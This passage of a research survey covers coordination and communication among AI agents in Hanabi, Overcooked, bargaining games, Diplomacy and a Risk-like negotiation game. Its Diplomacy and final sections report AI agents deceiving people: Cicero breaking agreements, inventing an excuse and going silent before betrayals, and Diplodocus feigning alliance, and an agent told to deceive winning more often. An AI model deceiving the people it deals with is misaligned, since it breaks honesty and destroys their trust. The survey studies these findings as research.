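Varied partners alone can't explain the advantage, because the partners in this training pool behaved less differently from one another than those in the pool of a competing method, CoMeDi (0.30 against 0.43 on the team's measure). The varied kitchens probably explain much of the advantage by exposing the agent to more situations, which fits Gessler and colleagues' diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues did not test the agent on OvercookedV2, where exposure to a wide range of situations is not enough.

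### Language models playing Hanabi

Agents trained from scratch have to learn what a hint is for, whereas large language models have already been trained on text about games, including Hanabi. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) tested 17 of these models in teams of two to five, with 40 games per model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and over 23 for the best specialised programs.

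Keeping track of the game was one difficulty. In the easier set-up, the prompt listed what each player could deduce about every card. When the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower.

Mixing models in a team did not make scores collapse, as mixing self-play agents does. With their own notes, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Replacing one of five o4-mini players with Grok 3 Mini raised the team's score by about 1.7. This suggests that the two models interpreted hints in compatible ways, though the test covered only this pair.

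Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, with four billion parameters, on ratings of possible Hanabi moves. Its score rose by 7.5 points. Its success rate also rose from about 61% to 72% on another cooperative task, in which ten copies of the model guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target.

### Coding agents with unfamiliar partners

The best models in that study came out in 2025, and newer ones do better when they write a program to play for them. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code, the rules of a game and two hours to produce a policy. The instructions asked for a policy that would work with independently written partners, and warned against private conventions. An agent could test its program by pairing it with copies of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners for testing. Each model did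 this six times, with differently worded instructions and no access to programs from other runs.

In all six OvercookedV2 kitchens, the resulting programs worked far better with programs from other runs than any earlier method had. The table also includes programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt, without running any code:

| Kitchen | Best of six earlier methods | GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
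|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 132 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 138 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 7 | 119 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 23 | 185 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 151 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 186 | 211 | 203 |

Programs by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best. In the Test-Time kitchens, the programs signalled a code, detected when their partner was not following it, and switched to another. In one version of Yokai, both models' programs scored higher when paired with programs from other runs (6.5 and 6.9) than pairs of people had in a small earlier test (5.7).

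In Hanabi, the programs scored lower than specialised neural networks with their own copies and with other runs. Some of the coding agents also received a description of the H-Group conventions, a published set that many human players use. One of these says, for example, that a hint of "5" can mean "do not discard this card". The last column gives the score with a hand-written bot that follows them:

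| Policy | Own copies | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
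| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

For the last row, the researchers trained a neural network by self-play and penalized it when it was unlikely to choose the written program's move. The network learned conventions that people use from the program and gained its skill through self-play. AlphaStar's training had a similar penalty for drifting away from human play.

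### What the models bring from pretraining

These scores might reflect an ability to reason about strangers, or knowledge that all the models picked up from similar text in pretraining. Chirra and colleagues found little sign that the models had memorised solutions to OvercookedV2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe what made them difficult. The two Claude models that the team questioned named all six, but no model could draw any of them exactly. In two new kitchens that the researchers designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 when paired with programs from other runs, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 31 and 36.

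Shared background knowledge is harder to rule out. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat every earlier method in all six kitchens before the model had seen a game played, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed. The evidence for shared conventions is more direct in Hanabi, where the four models tested earned 83% to 89% of the available points on questions about the H-Group conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote programs that averaged 14.87 with the H-Group bot without being given a description of the conventions, while no neural network trained from scratch reached 6.

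The instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest score a program could get playing with copies of itself, stronger models wrote programs that scored higher with their copies, but whose scores dropped more when they played with programs from other runs. Evidently, the models can create private codes but avoid them when they know the program will play with an unfamiliar partner.

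The results contradict the expectation that OvercookedV2 would need a new learning algorithm, and the earlier finding that programs written by language models coordinate badly even in simple games. They do not show how well agents can coordinate without a common background, which is the problem that other-play addresses. Chirra and colleagues tested their programs only with programs written by other language models, which had probably learned from much of the same human writing. That background should help with human partners, since people also rely on a shared sense of what an action means. Testing the programs with people in OvercookedV2 would show whether humans recognise the models' shared habits.

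## Bargaining agents: when messages carry information

Hanabi players share a score and may give only true hints, so a player has good reason to act on a hint. Two agents dividing a pile of goods want different divisions. If sending a message doesn't lower the sender's reward and nobody can check whether the message is true, each agent may gain by misleading the other. How much information the messages carry then depends on how far the agents' interests conflict and what each can verify.

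### Cheap talk in a zero-sum game

Let *v* be the value of a two-player zero-sum game without messages. With cheap talk added, player 1's average return at equilibrium is still *v*:

1. Player 1 can ignore every message it receives, send random symbols, and otherwise follow its equilibrium policy from the silent game.
2. Random symbols tell player 2 nothing. If player 2 reacts to them, it is only randomising its own actions, which it could already do in the silent game. Player 1 therefore averages at least *v*.
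3. Player 2 can do the same, and then player 1 averages at most *v*.
4. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to this plan, so player 1's return is exactly *v*.

In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player would still lose 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium if both players could make free announcements about their cards.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives the same result using a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the players the same payoffs as babbling. Garrido-Merchán translates this into reinforcement learning, where babbling is a channel that the agents ignore. Babbling is an equilibrium in every game with cheap talk, including common-payoff games, because a sender has no reason to be informative if nobody listens, and a receiver has no reason to listen to noise. Agents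 may therefore never start communicating, even when both would benefit.

The proof covers only equilibrium play. In matching pennies, a mismatcher that believed every announcement would lose every round to a matcher that announced heads and showed tails. The proof is also limited to two-player games, since in games with more players, such as Diplomacy, two players can use messages to coordinate against a third.

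### Partly aligned interests

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases between full agreement and full conflict. In the standard example, a sender learns a number θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a free message. The receiver then chooses an action *a*. Their losses are

receiver: (a − θ)²
sender: (a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal θ, and the sender wants it to be higher by a bias *b*.

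Exact reporting is unstable. If *b* is 0.1 and the receiver takes every report as exact, a sender that observes θ = 0.5 will report 0.6. The receiver then learns to subtract 0.1, and the sender exaggerates further.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the sender says "low" when θ is below a cutoff *t* and "high" otherwise. The receiver's best reply is the middle of the interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". A sender exactly at the cutoff must like both actions equally, so its preferred action, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

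t + b = (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) / 2, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. Messages reduce the receiver's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041.

Equilibria with more messages divide the range into more intervals, each longer by 4*b* than the one below it. *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, so there can be at most seven when *b* is 0.01 and two when it is 0.1. When *b* is 0.25 or more, only the babbling equilibrium exists. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

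Talk can help even when the sender always wants the same thing. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The goods' values to the buyer and the value of buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows what the goods are worth. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

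Learning agents need not settle into any of these equilibria. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model with a simple Q-learning program. They proved that when the sender has no bias, any stable outcome of learning achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication in their main set-up, even if the sender starts with meaningless messages. When the sender is biased, no outcome is stable. In simulations, the biased sender used one message for all high states and nearly exact messages for lower ones, but it kept inflating the lower messages, so their meanings kept changing. Both players still did better than in the best equilibrium. This result depends on the receiver always knowing the sender's current policy and reinterpreting each message immediately. A receiver that learned slowly might be misled by the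 inflation.

### Dividing items with offers or free symbols

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents could learn to bargain from reward alone. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a hidden value for each type of item, from 0 to 10 per item. The agents take turns proposing a division, and either can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a known limit one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

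The researchers varied two channels:

- The proposal channel shows each agent the other's proposed division, which is binding if the other agent accepts it.
- The symbol channel carries strings of symbols that have no meaning at the start and commit the sender to nothing.

Closing the proposal channel hides the proposals but does not remove them. An agent that accepts must then accept a division it cannot see.

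The team also varied the reward. A selfish agent receives the value of its own items. "Prosocial" agents both receive the sum,

R = R_A + R_B

which makes bargaining a common-payoff game. In one recorded game, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A valued them at 1, 7 and 9 each, and agent B at 7, 0 and 10. Agent A first proposed to take the cherries and the strawberry, for a joint value of 72. After B's message, it gave up the strawberry, which raised the joint value to 73. A selfish agent A would have lost 9 points by doing so, but a prosocial one gained 1.

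The table gives the agents' joint reward as a share of the maximum. Each cell shows the range that contains the middle half of the results:

| Open channels | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 0.81–0.95 | 0.89–1.0 |
| Symbols | 0.61–0.94 | 1.0–1.0 |
| Both | 0.81–0.95 | 0.88–1.0 |
| Neither | 0.62–0.97 | 0.93–1.0 |

Selfish agents bargained successfully when they could see each other's offers. They began with high demands, conceded over several turns and ended with roughly equal shares. Symbols alone did not help them; they averaged 0.75 with the symbol channel and 0.77 with no channel, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents averaged 0.95 with no channel, so they had little to gain from communicating. Their average rose to 0.99 with symbols and fell slightly to 0.93 with proposals.

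To find out what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. For prosocial pairs, it predicted B's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% when it received blank inputs. It predicted A's values correctly only 26% of the time. B had become the speaker and A the listener, although the rules did not assign these roles. For selfish pairs, the network did little better than chance.

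Cao and colleagues suggest that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge, and cite Crawford and Sobel for the claim that no communication is to be expected once interests differ by a finite amount. But in the standard example of that theory, messages remain informative up to a bias of 0.25. The rules of the bargaining game offer a more specific explanation for why the selfish agents' symbols failed. When proposals are hidden, the other agent cannot base its decision to accept on what the proposal contains. A selfish agent therefore does best to ask for everything, whatever it has said, and the selfish agents did so. Since no promise about the division could be believed, the game was a harsher test than a conflict of interest alone.

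Prosocial agents were also easy to exploit. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten others, some prosocial and some selfish. When the agent was selfish and only the symbol channel was open, it took 97% to 100% of the maximum reward it could get from the prosocial members. A shared reward supported communication in the one community that developed a useful language, but different pairs used symbols differently, even though every pair included the same agent.

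### Information at different levels of conflict

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes an experiment that continuously varies the conflict between a sender and a receiver. Each has a target on a circle, and the targets are *b* degrees apart. The sender knows both targets and sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each agent's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. If the receiver knows nothing about the targets, each agent loses 90 degrees on average. If it picks a point between the targets, their losses add up to *b*. Communication can therefore reduce their average combined loss by 180 − *b* degrees. At *b* = 0 their interests are identical, and at *b* = 180 their losses always add up to 180, so communication cannot reduce the total.

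Agents trained with standard methods communicated at intermediate levels of conflict, but they passed less information as the conflict grew. The researchers also distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation. If the targets are 120 degrees apart and the sender gets the receiver to pick the sender's own target, information has passed but only the sender has gained. The receiver loses 120 and would have done better to ignore the message. The researchers note that information can pass between learners even in a zero-sum signalling game if the learners have not reached equilibrium.

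The same team returned to the bargaining game but could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' results for the symbol channel. They found that agent A learned to hide its proposal. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents learned to communicate. They conclude that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it, which is a weaker requirement than a shared reward.

Language models don't have to invent a code, so experiments with them show the value of talk more directly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models claimed items from a limited shared supply. In the most competitive condition, they achieved 18.0% of the possible joint result without talking and 63.2% with several turns of cheap talk. Their claims stayed within the supply in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% with it. The models competed for some of the same items, but both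 benefited from keeping their combined claims within the supply. Even with talk, they reached the best joint result in only a third of the competitive rounds.

### Testing whether agents use a message

A message can carry information that the receiving agent doesn't use. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the other agent does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

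One of these, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log[p(a, m) / (p(a)p(m))]

The sum is over all pairs of actions and messages. It is zero if the message says nothing about the action. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-round games with partly conflicting payoffs that changed every round. Both agents saw the payoffs and could exchange messages before acting. Their speaker consistency was well above zero, which suggested that they were announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training with three changes:

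| Training | Consistency with 2 actions | Consistency with 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered in place of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.597 |
| No training for the part of the network that chooses messages | 0.171 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.020 |

The second row rules out useful communication as the cause, because no real message ever arrived. In the normal set-up, one network produced both the action and the message. Its inner layers learned to separate situations by the action each called for. The message came from the same layers, so it matched the action by accident. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the match almost disappeared.

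Lowe and colleagues test whether messages affect the listener by holding its observation fixed, substituting each possible message in turn, and measuring how much its choice of action changes. Changing the message had almost no effect in about 89% of the games with two actions and nearly all of those with eight. Each agent could already predict the other's action from the payoffs about as well as it could with the message.

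Simpler tests can mislead. Switching off the channel after training may cause a network to fail because it was never trained on blank inputs, even if the messages were useless. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that a channel's extra network capacity can help agents learn even when they don't communicate. Another measure, instantaneous coordination, tests for a correlation between one agent's message and the other's action across many games, but it can miss cases where an agent does respond to messages. If one agent always announces its action truthfully and the payoffs change every round, the best reply to the same announcement will also change, and the correlation may average out to zero.

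### Competing teams that talk

In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether competition between teams improves communication within them. Each team has two members who share a reward. One sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other knows which two of these attributes the team has to name and asks about them using only a few symbols.

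The researchers linked two such teams in three ways. They let each team overhear the other's conversation during training, told each team about the other's task, and changed the reward:

| | Team 2 correct | Team 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 correct | R, R | R, −100R |
| Team 1 wrong | −100R, R | −10R, −10R |

The first entry in each cell is team 1's reward. The next table shows percentage accuracy on new objects after different kinds of training. The winning team is normally the one that first mastered the training objects, but for teams trained separately, it is the one with the better validation score.

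| Training | Winning team | Losing team |
|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 45.6 | – |
| Two teams, trained separately | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Overhearing | 65.7 | 23.1 |
| Overhearing and knowledge of the other's task | 75.8 | 41.1 |
| Changed reward | 68.5 | 43.8 |
| Changed reward and overhearing | 78.3 | 28.3 |

The winning teams had no access to the other team's messages during the test, so what they had learned still helped without those messages. But looking only at the winning teams overstates the benefit. With the changed reward and overhearing, the two teams averaged about 53%, compared with 48% for two teams trained separately. Results also varied widely across the ten runs.

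The experiment provides little evidence about opposed interests. A team earns R for a correct answer whatever the other team does, so both teams can get the highest reward. The other team's result affects only the size of the penalty for a mistake. *Emergent Communication under Competition* makes the related criticism that these teams are not really competing. Overhearing the other team and knowing its task raised the winner's accuracy to 75.8% with no change to the reward, so much of the improvement may come from extra information during training.

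Liang and colleagues also report that competing teams communicated better, as measured by instantaneous coordination. With all three links, winning teams scored 0.834, against 0.675 for a team trained alone. Losing teams also beat the team trained alone, scoring 0.740, but named the attributes of new objects correctly only 28.9% of the time. A higher coordination score therefore did not reliably mean more useful messages. The theory would predict good communication within a team whether or not it has a rival, because teammates share a reward.

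### Cooperation with separate rewards and no messages

Agents with separate rewards can also learn to cooperate without a channel for messages. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each agent maximised only its own reward.

With repeated rounds, a player can respond to what the other has done, so defecting is not necessarily the better choice in the long run. The agents' networks had memory of the whole game. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against players that followed fixed rules. Each rule consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

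They learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against another learner, they ended up defecting. They also defected when the researchers told them at the start who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps, which they tested separately:

1. Varied opponents teach an agent to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game.
2. An adaptable agent is open to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen one learned to make cooperation worthwhile for it while keeping the larger share of the reward.
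3. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens this.

An agent that already knows its opponent's identity does not need to infer it from the opponent's moves, so the first step fails. Moves here partly serve as messages, as bets do in poker, because each agent bases its next choice on what the other has done.

Separate rewards therefore need not lead to conflict, even in a game where each player is tempted to defect in every round. The outcome depended on the training opponents and, in one test, also on the learning algorithm. In that test, both agents started out as extorters and trained against each other. Pairs trained with the new method, which predicts how the game will continue, moved steadily towards cooperation. Pairs trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went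 back to defecting.

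## Diplomacy with two players, with seven, and with negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe before the First World War. Unlike an agent that bargains with only one other agent, each player also has to decide whom to work with and whom to attack. Researchers have trained agents for a two-player version, the full game without messages, and the full game with negotiation.

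### A fixed total that still rewards cooperation

The map has 75 locations, and 34 of them contain a supply centre. Most players start with three centres and three units (armies or fleets), and one starts with four of each. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, help an army across water, or support another unit nearby, including a rival's. An attack succeeds only if more units back it than back the defender.

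A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Many games end in a draw instead, and researchers then usually divide one point according to the square of each player's number of centres, C:

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + … + C₇²)

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so any gain for one player is a loss for the others combined. Subtracting an equal seventh, 14.3%, from each of the seven players' scores makes the game zero-sum.

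In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have no shared reward, but two players can still gain by working together at the expense of the other five. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation almost essential to victory, even though only one player can win. As in the matching game made zero-sum by a passive player, allies must still coordinate even though the total reward is fixed. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to the same two enemy centres, and a single unit defends each centre. The allies capture a centre only if one attacks it and the other supports exactly that attack. They have four equally good ways to do this. If each ally chose at random among its four possible orders, attacking or supporting at either centre, they would succeed one time in four.

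### How DORA learns without human games

A unit has 26 possible orders on average, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. Earlier agents narrowed the choice by imitating people. Gray and colleagues' SearchBot learned from 46,148 online games and then looked one turn ahead. Its average score was 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, by self-play alone. One of its networks estimates every player's final score from a position, and another proposes combinations of orders. Each turn of training works as follows:

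1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 combinations of orders for each player.
2. The program works out the positions that these choices would lead to, and the value network scores them. The turn is now a small one-round game with known payoffs.
3. The program approximates an equilibrium of that game by regret matching. It plays the small game many times, and each player chooses an action more often the more it would have gained by choosing it in earlier rounds.
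4. The program looks for better moves. It takes a likely combination, picks a place on the map and changes the orders of the units around it. If the best of up to 1,000 such variations does clearly better against the equilibrium, the program adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again.
5. The players act according to the equilibrium, with some random choices, and the program adjusts both networks to match the results.

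The target for the value network resembles the one for the deep Q-networks that played Pong, with an average over the equilibrium in place of the maximum:

target = r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)

Here σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players choose the joint action *a*, and s′ is the position that follows.

DORA's search for new moves applies the idea behind PSRO, which grows a pool of policies, to the moves of a single turn. A game against a person showed why DORA needed this search. An earlier version, playing France, rated its position highly because none of the replies it had considered could trap its army in the Tyrol. Austria had more than four million legal combinations of orders, and people quickly spotted the only two that would force the army out in the wrong direction.

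### Two players: France against Austria

In a popular two-player version, France plays Austria on the full map. The rules are unchanged, but the game is now two-player and zero-sum, the setting in which self-play has a guarantee. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA after practicing against it as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after Bakhtin and colleagues corrected for luck in its own random choices.

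Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but exploitable. The team trained an adversary that started from DORA's networks and could query DORA's move probabilities. The adversary won 90.5% of games, and 85.8% when DORA also searched for new moves during play. Leading players who practiced against DORA did not find these weaknesses because the game has so many possible moves.

### Seven players: strong together, weak among strangers

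For the seven-player game without negotiation, the team placed one agent among six copies of another. DipNet, an older agent, only imitates human players. The last entry comes from testing two separately trained versions of DORA, each among six copies of the other.

| Single agent | Among six DipNet agents | Among six SearchBot agents | Among six DORA agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
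| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% |

A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORA agents. But a lone DORA agent got less than an equal share of the score against six SearchBots, and against six DipNet agents it scored less than half as much as a lone SearchBot did.

DORA also did badly among agents trained by the same method in a separate run, so the lack of human data cannot be the whole explanation. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for players' orders to match. If one group always has the northern unit attack and the southern unit support it, a newcomer with the opposite habit fails to coordinate with anyone. Equilibrium policies from separate runs are interchangeable in a two-player zero-sum game, but seven players can settle into different equilibria in which outsiders do badly.

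The team calls this the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy. The results show that separate runs can learn incompatible ways of playing, but nobody has checked that either way is an equilibrium, and regret matching has no general guarantee of finding one with seven players. The seven-player DORA also had a smaller network than the two-player version, because longer games with more players take more computation to simulate. The smaller network could make it a weaker player, but it would not explain why an outsider from another run did so badly.

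Starting from human play helped, but more self-play reduced the benefit against human-like players. One agent began with networks trained on human games and, during training, considered only moves that the human-trained network proposed. It averaged 36.3% against six human-like SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the influence of human play throughout training. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. In each turn's small game, each player then maximises its expected score minus a penalty, of strength λ, for departing from τ. The penalty has the same form as the one in NashPG, but here the reference is human play and stays fixed. Its main purpose is to keep self-play near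 the conventions that people use. When the expected score of each action, Q(a), has settled, the player's policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the rarer move would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the rarer move 29% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it does so 97% of the time. A small λ therefore lets the agent depart from human play when the gain is large enough, while it still chooses between equally good moves in the same proportions as people do.

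The program also allows for differences between people. While planning, it draws a random λ for each player, so some simulated players stay close to human habits and others mainly pursue a high score. The agent itself uses a small λ, so its play is close to a best response to that mixture. The team trained two versions of this agent, Diplodocus, with different sets of λ values.

In a tournament of 200 games, one agent at a time played against six people. The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games:

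| Agent | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or to separate it clearly from the best response to the imitation policy. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to support their main argument that self-play needs an anchor in human behaviour to do well in this game. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

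Even without messages, an agent can signal through its orders. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example recalled by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a later Diplomacy agent. Early in one game, Diplodocus moved into Zijlstra's home territory, which is normally an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, though this served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra read this as an offer of alliance and left some territory exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once. The orders worked as messages because they followed a custom that human players recognised, though one anecdote can't show whether the agent had planned the betrayal.

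### Cicero adds negotiation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to what they agree. Agents that invented their own language by self-play could not negotiate with people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore trained the language part of their agent, Cicero, on human conversations. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on 40,408 games containing almost 13 million messages, and combined it with a planner like the one in Diplodocus:

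1. The planner predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's conversations, then chooses orders for Cicero.
2. To decide what to propose to another player, it picks from that player's likely orders those that would be best for Cicero.
3. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

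The planner's value estimates came from self-play without conversation, because simulating the negotiations would have cost too much.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results show that the whole system played well with people, but not how much of its success came from talking to them.

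In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Messages restricted to game moves did best, gaining the senders about 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France rather than Russia gained 2.8 centres. However, the copies all used the same planner, so they may have depended less on messages than people would.

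The researchers then ran 24 games in which people knew they might be facing Cicero. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with the roughly 14 they would have won if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to change a person's planned move, while people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade each other. Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly through its choice of moves.

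Other evidence on the value of negotiation is also mixed. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that human players who discussed moves more often tended to gain more centres that year, with a correlation of 0.24. But players in a strong position may have more to discuss. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play France against six copies of a smaller model. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation and by only 0.65 with it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues suggest that o3's friendly relations made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, though 20 games per model is a small sample.

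### Honest messages and broken agreements

The Cicero team described its messages as largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from Cicero's games: a commitment that Cicero never planned to keep, an attack on a player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement, and a false story about a girlfriend after a ten-minute outage.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Cicero works. Its messages are meant to match its plan at the time, but it makes a new plan after every message it sends or receives. It can therefore make a promise that matches its plan, then change the plan and attack. Its filter for contradictions also caught only 65% of them in a test.

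Cicero could also mislead by staying silent. According to Zijlstra, it often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray, because the filters rejected honest messages that would have given the plan away. On the next turn, it sometimes apologised for not having seen the player's message in time. Human players often send such excuses after a silence, so the model probably learned this one from their games. Zijlstra says the excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero used it only once with the same player.

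### Cooperate to Compete

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a game that depends less on planning and more on negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories in a simplified variant of the board game Risk. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to succeed wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but agreements are not binding. Players can also place troops on an opponent's territory to strengthen it, so promises of support have value.

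The team ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of them, one person faced three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in every seat. The middle column below combines six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| | People | Six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
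| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder than the models and gave away less. The clearest difference was that the models promised support at least six times as often. O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable than the models, but their tests support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They give people's rate of closing deals as 73.5% in the introduction and 83.5% elsewhere, but both figures are below the models' rates. Bargaining style alone does not determine who wins, since Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers most readily and still won about as often as people did.

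The researchers next changed one agent's instructions or its access to negotiation, and tested it from 162 starting positions against unmodified models:

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiate with one partner only | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seek more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

An agent won little more than half as often when it couldn't negotiate. Its three opponents could still make deals with each other, so the drop measures the disadvantage of being the only player left out. If nobody could negotiate, the four players would still win an average of a quarter of the games each.

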